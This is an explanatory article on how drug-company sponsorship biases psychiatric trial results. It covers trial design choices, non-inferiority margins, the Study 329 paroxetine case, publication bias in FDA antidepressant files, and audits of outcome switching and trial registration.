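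When writing up the results, authors often described findings in the sponsor's favour at length and put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end of the results section, or left them out. One abstract reported a significant advantage in movement side effects for the sponsor's drug, but listed the side effects on which it did worse without stating whether those differences were significant.

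Authors can also choose how to handle patients who drop out. One method analyses only the patients still in the trial, and another carries each dropout's last score forward to the end. When the second method showed no difference between sertindole and risperidone, the report presented the first method's result as significant.

Repeated publication makes one trial look like several. Companies presented the same trial on different conference posters with different first authors, and some later papers analysed part of a trial's data without mentioning the original report. A doctor who sees three favourable reports of one trial may think three groups of patients did well. For this reason, Heres and colleagues left secondary publications out of their count.

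### Non-inferiority trials

A superiority trial tests whether one treatment is better than another, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. Non-inferiority is often worth testing because a drug that works nearly as well may have fewer side effects. Researchers should set the margin in advance. They declare the new drug non-inferior if even the least favourable value in the confidence interval for the difference between the drugs lies within the margin.

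Heres and colleagues criticised two trials of ziprasidone that set the threshold for non-inferiority at just over 60% of the comparison drug's effect. If the comparison drug lowers symptom scores by 20 points, the threshold is about 12 points and the margin is about 8. The new drug's average reduction must be somewhat above 12, because the whole confidence interval has to clear the threshold. Larger trials have narrower intervals, so their average can be closer to 12.

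| Width of the interval for the difference | Smallest average reduction that passes | How much worse the new drug is (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points either way | 18 points | 2 points (4 better to 8 worse) |
| 3 points either way | 15 points | 5 points (2 to 8 worse) |
| 1 point either way | 13 points | 7 points (6 to 8 worse) |

In the second and third rows, the interval excludes zero, so the new drug is significantly worse than the old one, but the company can still correctly call it non-inferior. A lenient margin also makes the trial cheaper. If two drugs are equal, a trial with an 8-point margin needs about a quarter as many patients as one with a 4-point margin.

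The 20 points also include any improvement patients would have had on a placebo. If that were 10 points, the old drug would account for the other 10, and a new drug on which scores fell by 13 points would account for only 3.

Janssen also complained that Lilly's trial had used a one-sided test on the main symptom score, which could show that olanzapine was equivalent or better but not that risperidone was better. Lilly's researchers replied that they had used this test in only one analysis and conventional two-sided tests in all the others.

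Non-inferiority trials succeed very often when companies fund them. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the trial reports published in 2011 and found 319 head-to-head trials with at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of these, which enrolled 82% of all the patients. Flacco and colleagues called a trial favourable if, on at least one main outcome, the experimental treatment was significantly better or, in a non-inferiority or equivalence trial, stayed within the margin. (An equivalence trial tests whether two treatments differ by less than a margin in either direction.)

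Company-funded trials had higher odds of a favourable result (odds ratio 2.8, interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 60% of the other trials were favourable, about 81% of the company-funded trials would be, a risk ratio of 1.35. That ratio is close to the Cochrane review's figure for drug and device studies generally. Among non-inferiority and equivalence trials, 55 of the 57 company-funded trials (96%) were favourable, compared with 20 of the 28 others (71%).

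Drugs of the same class often work about equally well, and a company that expects its drug to match a rival has good reason to choose a non-inferiority design, so a success rate of 96% does not prove that the margins were too wide. But doctors learn little from trials that almost never fail, and a generous margin can hide a real disadvantage.

Rival companies could check each other's designs if they ran trials together, but they almost never do. Only 23 of the 182 company-funded trials had more than one company as a sponsor, and only three compared two companies' drugs with joint funding from both. Heres and colleagues had suggested the simpler remedy of asking the rival manufacturer to propose the dose range and the schedule of increases for its own drug.

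### Whether the design choices caused the results

Heres and colleagues did not show that these choices produced the 27 favourable abstracts. They called their analysis speculative, described most of the problems as subtle, and did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead. They thought the only way to test whether a suspect feature had mattered was to repeat the trial without it, though researchers have also studied the question statistically, using antidepressant trials.

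These findings also warrant caution because the two readers who searched for sources of bias knew who had sponsored each trial and were looking for features that helped the sponsor. Almost any trial has some debatable dose or entry rule, so a motivated reader could probably find one even if it had no effect on the result.

Publicly funded trials have these problems too. CATIE, a large US government-funded comparison of antipsychotics, found olanzapine the most effective of the drugs it tested. *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy* objects that CATIE gave less than ideal doses of quetiapine, ziprasidone and risperidone. It also points out that switching drugs is risky for fairly stable patients, and that 51% of the olanzapine patients could start their assigned drug without stopping another, compared with 30% of the ziprasidone patients. No company had chosen that design to sell olanzapine. Company-funded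 trials are suspicious because their debatable choices so often favour the sponsor's drug.

### Study 329 and the manipulation of results

Unlike a design choice, which affects what a trial measures, manipulation misrepresents what the trial measured. Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents, is a well-documented case of manipulation. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, funded the trial, which assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

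Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial from the company's records, following the original protocol. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and was well short of the 4 points the protocol had set as clinically meaningful. None of the other outcomes named in the protocol showed a significant benefit either. The only significant results in the 2001 paper came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol. The company said it had added them in an analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, but Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for that plan and never received it.

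The reporting of harms was worse. The company's coding system classed suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", a term that few readers would connect with suicide. The 2001 paper reported 5 patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour on paroxetine and 1 on placebo. The company's internal report listed 7 and 1, and the reanalysis found 11 and 2. The paper also left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients and grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness. It listed 265 adverse events on paroxetine, compared with 338 in the company's report and 481 in the reanalysis.

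Even in the 2001 paper, nobody seems to have invented the main results, as Le Noury and colleagues found no significant discrepancies in the primary efficacy data. The paper misled readers by introducing outcomes later, leaving out events and using misleading labels. Some of the practices in the antipsychotic trials, such as leaving out unfavourable results, are similar. Readers can at least see the others. For example, a psychiatrist who reads that a trial allowed 12 mg of risperidone can object to the dose. No reader of the 2001 paper could have found the missing suicidal events, and Le Noury and colleagues needed access to some 77,000 pages of patient records.

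Several of the reanalysts had joined the project because they doubted the original conclusions, and they acknowledged that readers might see them as biased. To limit any bias, they coded the adverse events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and they made the data available to others. Some of their decisions about individual suicidal events can be disputed, but the failure on the main outcomes does not depend on them.

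Keller stood by the original conclusions, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015), and GSK has denied that the article was false or misleading. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, which included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and allegedly helping to prepare and publish a misleading journal article. The journal did not attach an expression of concern to the paper until September 2025, after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed that suit in March 2026 without ruling on the science, and the journal's own review was still open in April, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

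## Antidepressant trials of the same drugs with different funders

The drug company Wyeth launched the antidepressant venlafaxine (Effexor) in 1993 and, over the next decade and a half, funded a series of trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's fluoxetine (Prozac). Venlafaxine did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All the trials were randomised and double-blind, and they compared the two drugs on the same standard outcomes. The economist Tamar Oostrom uses this example to introduce *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), a study of sponsorship in psychiatric drug trials.

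This example alone is weak evidence that funding affects results. If venlafaxine's 13 wins were spread at random among the 17 trials, the three trials with other funding would include at most one win about 12% of the time. Oostrom therefore looked for the same pattern in 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

Each comparison involves the same drugs whoever funds the trial, so the usual defence of industry trials, that companies pay to test better drugs, cannot explain a difference in results. If venlafaxine's advantage over fluoxetine changes with the funder, the cause must be something other than the drugs, such as how researchers ran the trials, which patients they enrolled, when the trials took place, or which results were published.

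### How Oostrom coded sponsorship

Most of the antidepressant data came from *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018), a review based on a search for both published and unpublished trials. A similar 2013 review supplied the antipsychotic trials.

Oostrom coded sponsorship separately for each drug in a trial. A drug counts as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, if an author worked for that company, if the data came from the company's website, or if the authors named the company in their acknowledgements or conflict-of-interest statement. For example, if a trial compares escitalopram, venlafaxine and a placebo, and one author works for Forest, which marketed escitalopram in the US, only escitalopram counts as sponsored.

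"Unsponsored" often means that a rival company paid for the trial. Only 54 of the 509 trials had no sponsored drug, and government agencies funded 20 of those. The study therefore provides much more evidence about switching from one company's funding to another's than about switching from company to public funding.

The definition of sponsorship is also broad, since a treatment group counts as sponsored if an author declared a tie to a company. About 7% of the groups counted for that reason alone. Dropping this criterion lowers the main estimate only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15 standard deviations.

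### What the regression holds fixed

In 29 placebo-controlled trials of paroxetine that involved the drug's maker, 46.5% of patients on paroxetine responded, meaning that their depression scores fell by at least half. On placebo, 30.5% responded, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the one such trial without the maker's involvement, 25.0% responded on paroxetine and 22.6% on placebo, a gap of 2.4 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair of treatments is the difference between the two gaps, about 14 points.

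In 15 of the 25 comparisons between two antidepressants, all the unsponsored data came from a single trial, which is a poor basis for one side of a comparison. Still, the sponsorship effect was positive in most comparisons: 4 of 5 with placebo, 18 of the 25 between antidepressants, and 9 of 12 between antipsychotics.

Oostrom then combined all the trials in a regression, which in simplified form is:

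efficacy = baseline for this drug against this opponent + β × sponsored + controls + error

"Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not, so β is the sponsorship effect. Efficacy is how much better the drug did than placebo or, if the pair includes no placebo, than the less effective drug. The regression gives venlafaxine one baseline against fluoxetine and another against placebo, so it never compares a trial that used a weak comparator with one that used a strong comparator. The main regression controls for the symptom scale and the decade of publication, but not for dose, trial length or type of patient, which Oostrom tested separately.

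Without these baselines, sponsored treatments lead by 0.38 standard deviations, more than twice the final estimate. Part of that larger figure arises because no company sponsors a placebo, but Oostrom also found that companies tested more effective drugs and chose weaker comparison treatments. The main estimate excludes both advantages, although choosing a weak comparison treatment is itself a way to get a favourable result.

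### How large the effect is

| Trials compared | Sponsorship effect (standard error) | Average lead | Effect as a share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published trials | 0.17 (0.05) | 0.35 | 49% |
| Drug against placebo | 0.27 (0.10) | 0.49 | 55% |
| Drug against drug | 0.12 (0.06) | 0.25 | 50% |
| Antidepressants | 0.22 (0.07) | 0.36 | 60% |
| Antipsychotics | 0.09 (0.06) | 0.31 | 30% |
| Pairs with at least one unsponsored trial | 0.16 (0.06) | 0.41 | 39% |
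| Pairs tested only in company-funded trials | 0.25 (0.11) | 0.30 | 83% |

A drug's average lead is 0.35 standard deviations, and its maker's involvement increases that lead by 0.17, or about half. It also raises the drug's chance of showing a statistically significant advantage by 10 percentage points (from a base of 24%) and its chance of ranking first in its trial by 28 points (from 39%).

Oostrom's figure of 0.17 standard deviations cannot be compared with those in most reviews of antidepressants, because it uses the spread of results among treatment groups, whereas effect sizes normally use the spread of scores among patients. Response rates are easier to interpret. In the simple comparisons of antidepressants, a drug's advantage in response rate was about 10 percentage points larger over placebo and 7 points larger over another drug when its maker was involved.

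The bottom two rows of the table are consistent with incentives affecting results. When a company's trials are compared with unsponsored ones, only one side has a reason to favour a drug. Results should differ more when two rivals test the same pair of drugs, because each has a reason to favour its own. The estimates (39% and 83%) fit this pattern, but the standard errors are large enough for chance to explain the difference between them.

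The effect was not statistically significant for antipsychotics. However, the antipsychotic trials made up only a quarter of the data, and their estimate did not differ significantly from the one for antidepressants, so the two results don't contradict each other. Oostrom's findings about causes come mainly from antidepressants and may not apply to the trials that Heres and colleagues studied.

Giving larger trials more weight reduces the estimated overall effect to 0.10, as does excluding trials from before 1991. Both choices are reasonable, and both estimates are still statistically significant, but they put the effect at about a third of the average lead rather than half. *The effect of study sponsorship on a systematically evaluated body of evidence*, an earlier analysis of published head-to-head trials of fluoxetine and similar drugs, calls the effect modest.

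Luck in early trials explains at most a small part of what remains. A drug wins approval partly because its early trials went well, and some of those went well by chance. Drug makers run most of the early trials, so later trials by others would look worse even if everyone were honest. Within a drug pair, sponsored trials were published about four years earlier than the others. But when Oostrom used only trials published after approval, the estimated sponsorship effect fell by just 15%.

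### Testing for differences in design

Oostrom found that sponsored trials had slightly older patients than other trials of the same drugs, but were similar in size, length, dose, dropout, share of women and how ill the patients were at the start. This is some evidence against the idea that companies get better results by designing trials in their own favour, though Oostrom could not measure every feature of the trials.

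Adjusting for all these features lowered the estimate only from 0.17 to 0.16. Comparing only trials that gave the drug at the same minimum dose also gave an estimate of 0.16. When Oostrom matched on age, sex and severity as well, the estimate was 0.19, though with a much larger standard error.

Oostrom also tested whether companies choose trial conditions that suit their own drug. Some drugs may work better in older patients, and others in more severe depression. Oostrom estimated how trial features like these were related to each drug's results, and used this to predict how well the drug would do in each trial. If companies were choosing favourable conditions, the predictions would be higher for sponsored drugs. They were higher by only 0.006 standard deviations, or 4% of the sponsorship effect.

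The confidence interval for that 4% runs from −38% to 45%, so the measured features could account for nearly half of the effect. The dose was also missing for 23% of treatment groups and the share of women for 45%. Oostrom filled these gaps with averages, which makes real differences harder to detect.

The tests are also poorly suited to the dosing problems in the antipsychotic trials. Doses that are too high or too low can both make the comparison drug look worse, but the two can cancel out in an average across drugs. The prediction test treats each drug separately, but it assumes that a higher dose is always better or always worse, when the best dose is often in the middle. The comparison at equal doses holds the dose of the sponsor's drug constant, but not the dose of the drug it is compared with.

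The data left out many design choices. Oostrom lists patients' willingness to keep taking the drug, their other illnesses and how closely staff monitored them. The data also lacked the speed of dose increases and whether trials excluded patients who had already failed on one of the drugs. The study did not look at side effects, though an excessive dose of a rival drug does much of its damage through them. The tests are good evidence against large, simple differences in dose or patients, but weak evidence against the subtler choices that Heres and colleagues described.

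### Trials that journals never published

Publication bias can produce a sponsorship effect even if every trial is fair. Imagine two equally good antidepressants whose makers each run ten trials comparing them. By chance, each company's drug comes out ahead in five of its own trials. If both companies publish only their wins, the sponsor's drug will have won all ten published trials. The ten unpublished trials fully explain this pattern, although a reader would suspect rigged designs.

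The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979, according to Sparks (2009), *Prying Open the File Drawer*. In Rosenthal's worst case, a treatment does nothing, journals publish the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers.

Researchers usually cannot see the results of unpublished trials. Antidepressants are an exception because of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, state in advance how it will analyse the data, and submit the results whatever they are. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with the published journal articles. Rosenthal was a co-author, and Erick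 Turner had once reviewed drugs for the FDA. The study covered 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals as positive. Of the 36 that it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in a form that suggested success, and only 3 appeared as failures. A doctor who read every article would therefore have seen 48 successes in 51 trials (94%).

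The 11 recast trials are examples of outcome switching or something close to it. None showed a significant benefit on the main outcome named in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

Leaving some trials unpublished and reporting others more favorably both inflated the drugs' apparent benefit. The average effect size against placebo was 0.31 in the complete FDA data, 0.37 in the FDA data for the published trials alone, and 0.41 in the journal articles. So a little over half of the inflation came from omitting the unpublished trials, and the rest came from how the articles reported the published ones. All 12 drugs still beat placebo in the full data, but by less than in the journal articles.

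The inflation ranged from 11% to 69% depending on the drug, which matters to a doctor choosing between them. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that every fluoxetine trial in the FDA files had been published, while 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials had not. Anyone ranking these drugs from journal articles would be comparing all of the fluoxetine trials with only some of the sertraline and bupropion trials.

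Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had never submitted the unpublished trials or editors had rejected them. They also did not count articles that covered several trials, so some results they classed as unpublished were in print. Because companies had sponsored all 74 trials, the study cannot show whether independent researchers would have published unfavorable results more often.

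Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the earlier study with 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) were published as failures, compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs, whose trials the update counted slightly differently. Six were not published. The remaining two appeared only in an article that pooled them and handled dropouts by a different method, which turned two non-significant results into a significant one.

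For the newer drugs, the effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, a gap of 0.05, which is half the earlier one. The gap disappeared when the researchers kept only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but this is a lenient test, because the FDA approves the doses that did well. All the bias among the newer drugs came from two of them, desvenlafaxine and vilazodone. Five of vilazodone's seven trials were negative, and none of the five was published. For the two drugs approved in 2013, the published results matched the FDA files. Four drugs are too few to establish a trend, but they show that companies can report negative trials.

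### How much of the sponsorship effect missing trials explain

The Turner studies show that companies' failed trials often went unpublished. Selective publication can explain the sponsorship effect only if publication also depends more on the result when the drug's own maker is involved. Oostrom tested this using 77 unpublished trials. Among trials of the same drug pair, a result one standard deviation better raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points for sponsored drugs and 3 points for others. The 3-point increase could be due to chance. The difference is much smaller (9 points against 6) when the comparison ignores which drugs were tested.

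Oostrom then added the unpublished trials to the published ones and estimated the sponsorship effect again. Many more trials probably remain unknown, so Oostrom had to guess how many. Oostrom found 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, early enough for their results to have appeared before the data ended. The dataset contained results for only 23% of them, which suggests that about four trials take place for every one whose results are available. The simulation uses copies of the known unpublished trials in place of the missing ones.

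| Assumption | Share of all trials unpublished | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 77 known unpublished trials are the only ones | 13% | 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial stands for four | 38% | About 50% |
| Every trial in the dataset, published or not, stands for four | 74% | About 90% |

Oostrom concludes from this that publication bias explains most of the effect, but calls the exercise back-of-the-envelope and reports large standard errors. The conclusion also depends heavily on the last row, where three-quarters of the treatment groups are copies of the same 197, so if those groups are unusual, the result will be too.

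The simulation also assumes that the trials nobody has seen resemble the unpublished trials that came to light. It assumes that the registry lists every trial since 2005, that the dataset includes every registered trial that will ever be published, and that the rate of missing results from 2006 to 2010 also applies to trials from the 1980s and 1990s, which make up much of the data. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because some registered trials probably stopped early for lack of patients and so had no unfavourable result to hide. If the unseen trials were less damaging to sponsors than the known ones, the simulation exaggerates the role of publication bias.

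As a rough check, 31% of the older antidepressant trials in the FDA files were unpublished, which lies between the first two rows of the table and would imply a fall of somewhat less than half. But those trials took place before approval, when the company had to give the FDA its results. Most of Oostrom's took place after approval, when companies run trials largely to compete with other drugs and can more easily withhold the results of a failed trial. Turner and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured reporting bias in post-approval trials. A figure between a third and nine-tenths seems defensible.

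Other evidence suggests publication bias. The sponsorship effect was smaller after journals began to require trial registration in 2005, as one would expect if hidden trials had been causing it. In the unpublished trials, the sponsor's drug did worse than the same drug did without its maker's involvement. This second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because if companies hide their failures, the hidden trials will be failures however they were designed.

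Biased design and publication bias can also combine. A company that tests its drug against a poorly dosed rival will win more often, and it can then leave its remaining losses unpublished. For antidepressants, the evidence for publication bias is stronger, since FDA files document it trial by trial, while the case for biased design rests on features that might have helped a sponsor. But Oostrom's results do not rule out biased design, and they offer little evidence about antipsychotics, for which questionable doses are documented.

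### Drugs against psychotherapy

Drug companies also support some trials that compare antidepressants with psychotherapy, where their interest is only in the drug. A meta-analysis of 45 such trials in adults with depression found almost no difference overall. In the 20 trials with company support, the drugs did slightly better, with an effect size of 0.11 (interval 0.02 to 0.21). In the 21 trials without it, psychotherapy did better by 0.10, but the interval ran from 0.09 in favour of the drugs to 0.29 in favour of psychotherapy. The other four trials did not report their funding.

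The difference between the two sets of trials was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). In 11 of the 20 supported trials, the company had supplied only free medication. Excluding those 11 increased the drugs' lead to 0.17, as one would expect if funding affects results more than free medication does. But the difference between funders depended on four trials without company support that had extreme results, three of them in favour of psychotherapy. Excluding these four removed psychotherapy's lead and made the difference non-significant. The comparison also did not match trials by drug and therapy, whereas Oostrom's matched them by drug pair.

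The researchers also found authors with financial ties to drug companies in 15 trials. In five of these, the article had not disclosed the ties, and the researchers found them only by checking the authors' other papers. The drugs did slightly better in the 15 trials than in the rest, but the difference again fell just short of statistical significance.

Trials without company money can also be biased. Psychotherapists can earn royalties from treatment manuals and fees from training courses, and the meta-analysis did not count these because few articles report them. It also did not measure which treatment the researchers believed in. Researchers who favoured psychotherapy, as well as companies that favoured drugs, could therefore have contributed to the gap between the two sets of trials.

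## Trial registration and audits of switched outcomes

Drug companies could leave failed antidepressant trials unpublished because doctors had no public list of the trials that had taken place. Trial registration provides this list by having researchers publicly record a trial's design and main outcomes before they enrol patients. Readers can then see that the trial exists and compare its plan with the published paper.

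### What the rules require

A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, but journals pushed hardest for researchers to use it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors agreed to publish only trials that researchers had registered before enrolling patients. Oostrom reports that the rule applied to trials starting from 1 July 2005, and that researchers with older trials had until 13 September of that year to register them. According to NEJM Clinician, an entry must give the main and secondary outcomes, when researchers will measure them, the funding source and the study design.

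The editors' rule concerns plans, and a 2007 US law added a duty to report results. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical trial transparency enforcement* (2026), results from most trials the law covers must reach ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. The duty applies to good and bad results, even if the product never goes on sale. The FDA first sends a warning and then a formal notice of noncompliance. If the violation continues for 30 days after the notice, the fine can reach $10,000 a day, according to FDA slides.

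A company that follows these rules can no longer hide that a trial took place. It can still change the main outcome, but anyone who compares the paper with the registry can catch the change. It is also still free to choose the comparison drug, the doses and the patients. Eli Lilly could have registered its trial of olanzapine against 4 to 12 mg of risperidone, followed the plan exactly and obtained the same result. Janssen would have been able to see the dose range earlier, but nobody at the registry would have told Lilly to change it.

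### How choosing an outcome afterwards misleads

Measuring many outcomes gives a useless drug many chances to look effective, as with the batteries of memory tests in the antipsychotic trials. Each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant difference in the drug's favour even if the drug does nothing. If a company measures n independent outcomes and afterwards calls the best one the main outcome, the chance of a false success rises to 1 − 0.975ⁿ. This is 12% for five outcomes, 30% for 14 and 50% for 27, though it is lower if the outcomes are correlated.

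Choosing the best-looking outcome after the trial also exaggerates the size of the benefit. In a trial with 100 patients per group, chance moves each effect size up or down by about 0.14 (one standard error). If the drug is useless, an outcome chosen in advance will show an effect size of zero on average, but the best of five independent outcomes will average about 0.16. That is about half the 0.31 that Turner and colleagues found for antidepressants in the FDA's files.

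Naming the main outcome in advance brings the chance of a false success back to 2.5%. Researchers can still report the other outcomes, and readers will know to treat a surprising result among them as something to test in the next trial.

### Audits before and after the 2005 rule

Before registries were common, outsiders rarely saw a trial's plan. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues searched the paper files of two Danish ethics committees and found 274 protocols for randomised trials approved in 1994 and 1995. Researchers had never begun, finished or published 172 of the trials, which left 102 to compare with the journal articles. The 102 trials had a median of 27 outcomes each.

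Of the 82 trials with an identifiable main outcome, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between protocol and article, and none of the articles acknowledged a change. In 26 trials the article demoted a main outcome to a lesser one, and in 20 it omitted a main outcome. Twelve articles promoted a lesser outcome to a main one, and 11 introduced a main outcome that the protocol did not mention. Some trials had more than one of these discrepancies.

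It is less clear that the changes were self-serving. They favoured statistically significant results in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and were mixed or impossible to classify in the other 21. There is better evidence of bias in how fully the articles reported each outcome. Significant efficacy outcomes had higher odds of being reported with enough data for a meta-analysis (odds ratio 2.4, interval 1.4 to 4.0). For example, the odds ratio would be about 2.4 if articles fully reported 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the rest.

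Of the 49 researchers who answered a questionnaire, 42 said they had no unreported outcomes. The documents showed that all 42 were wrong, so asking researchers could not replace reading the protocols.

Chan and colleagues found no link between funding source and the strength of the reporting bias. Companies alone had funded 61% of the trials with a changed main outcome and 49% of the others, a gap that chance could explain. Selective reporting of outcomes seems to be common among trial researchers in general, which fits the Cochrane review's finding that it was no worse in company-funded studies.

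In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues made a similar comparison using registry entries. They examined 323 trials published in 2008 in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers had not registered 28% of the trials, had registered 14% only after the trial ended, and had registered another 12% without a clear main outcome. Only 147 trials had adequate entries, a category that included entries made while the trial was running.

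The published main outcome differed from the registered one in 46 of those 147 trials (31%), a figure that *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) also cites. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the direction of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 it favoured significant results, a much more lopsided split than in the Danish result. The lower rate of discrepancies may not be an improvement, however, because protocols are usually more detailed than registry entries, so an auditor can find more discrepancies when checking a publication against a protocol.

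### The COMPare project

In *COMPare*, a team at Oxford (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that says authors should report every outcome they planned and declare any later change. The team compared each paper with a protocol from before the trial began or, if none was public, with the registry entry. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change. Whenever it found an undeclared discrepancy, it sent the journal a short letter for publication to correct the record.

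| Journal | Trials checked | Main outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter, but this sounds worse than it is because one missing secondary outcome was enough to require one. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a main outcome altogether. The papers reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without saying that these were new. The *BMJ* and the *Annals* published too few of the trials to allow a ranking of the journals.

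Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the discrepancies made treatments look better, and they broke the results down by journal, not by funder. Their audit therefore measures how often papers departed from their plans, but not how much bias resulted or whether company-funded trials did worse than others.

### What editors and authors replied

The *New England Journal* told the COMPare team that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that it lacked space for every secondary outcome, and that interested readers could compare a paper with its registration and protocol. That comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial, so few readers will do it. Lack of space is also a poor explanation for papers that add five unplanned outcomes. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that errors in registrations were "more of an issue for the individuals overseeing the trial registries." *The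 Lancet* printed most of the letters, after an average of 150 days, but left the authors to answer and gave no view of its own. The *BMJ* accepted its letters as online comments and formally corrected one trial.

Editors at the *Annals* made the most substantial case against the project. They argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, that early registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship." Researchers do sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome, and CONSORT allows this as long as the paper discloses the change. In the *Annals* trials, 6% of the new outcomes had such a disclosure. The editors also said that the discrepancies they had reviewed would not change how anyone read the trials. That may be true of those papers, but readers can't know without seeing the missing outcomes.

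Some criticisms were mistaken. *Annals* editors said that the method required an exact word match between registry and paper, which it did not. The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of supposed errors in the team's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. One item concerned a blood test planned for four weeks after treatment ended, but the result the editors pointed to in the paper came from the fourth week of treatment. The team acknowledged two errors of its own among 756 discrepancies.

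In a companion paper with the same main title, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of trial authors and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements. They were assessing responses to their own letters, and at least two of the trial authors' objections deserve more consideration.

The investigators in the PATHWAY-2 trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure said they had published a detailed analysis plan before they knew which patients had received which drug. CONSORT sets an earlier deadline for fixing outcomes, the start of the trial. Still, researchers who fix their outcomes while blinded cannot pick the ones that favour a drug, so the practice gives much of the protection that registration is meant to give. A published plan is much stronger evidence of the timing, which outsiders otherwise often have to take on trust.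 The researchers who reanalysed Study 329, for example, never saw its analysis plan.

The other objection was to how the audit team counted outcomes. A trial published in the *BMJ* measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, and the audit team counted each unplanned time point as a separate outcome, which gave 21 new outcomes. The trial's authors thought this exaggerated the problem. It does inflate the average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial, but having six follow-up dates to choose from gives researchers a real opportunity to pick the best result.

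### Compliance in 2026

Recent audits still find switched outcomes, but the rate depends heavily on which documents the auditors compare. In *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026) compared the first and latest registry entries for 54 trials. In 26 (48%), researchers had made a major change affecting a main outcome, such as adding or removing one. Including smaller changes, researchers had altered 51 trials, almost always after data collection for the main outcome had ended. In about 90% of the 51, they disclosed nothing in the registry or the paper.

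Some of these changes are probably harmless, since the most common kind was a clearer or more specific definition. The two raters agreed on how serious the changes were in only 74% of trials. Industry-funded trials had much lower odds of a major change (odds ratio 0.2, interval 0.0 to 0.7). That group included only 18 trials and the analysis did not adjust for other differences, but one would expect the opposite result if companies were mainly responsible for major changes.

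*Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) compares papers with the final registry entry, which misses any change that researchers had already copied into the registry. It gives a far lower rate, with different main outcomes in 8 of 45 trials (18%), though secondary outcomes differed in 30. In some fields, early registration is still rare. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Researchers had registered only 13 in advance, and just four of those 13 papers reported a single main outcome that matched a single, unaltered one in the registry.

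Many sponsors also fail to post results. The FDA (2026) found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to be covered by the law and past their deadline. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The percentage alone cannot support that accusation, because sponsors may also fail to post results through neglect. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* adds that the agency did not say which years it had examined.

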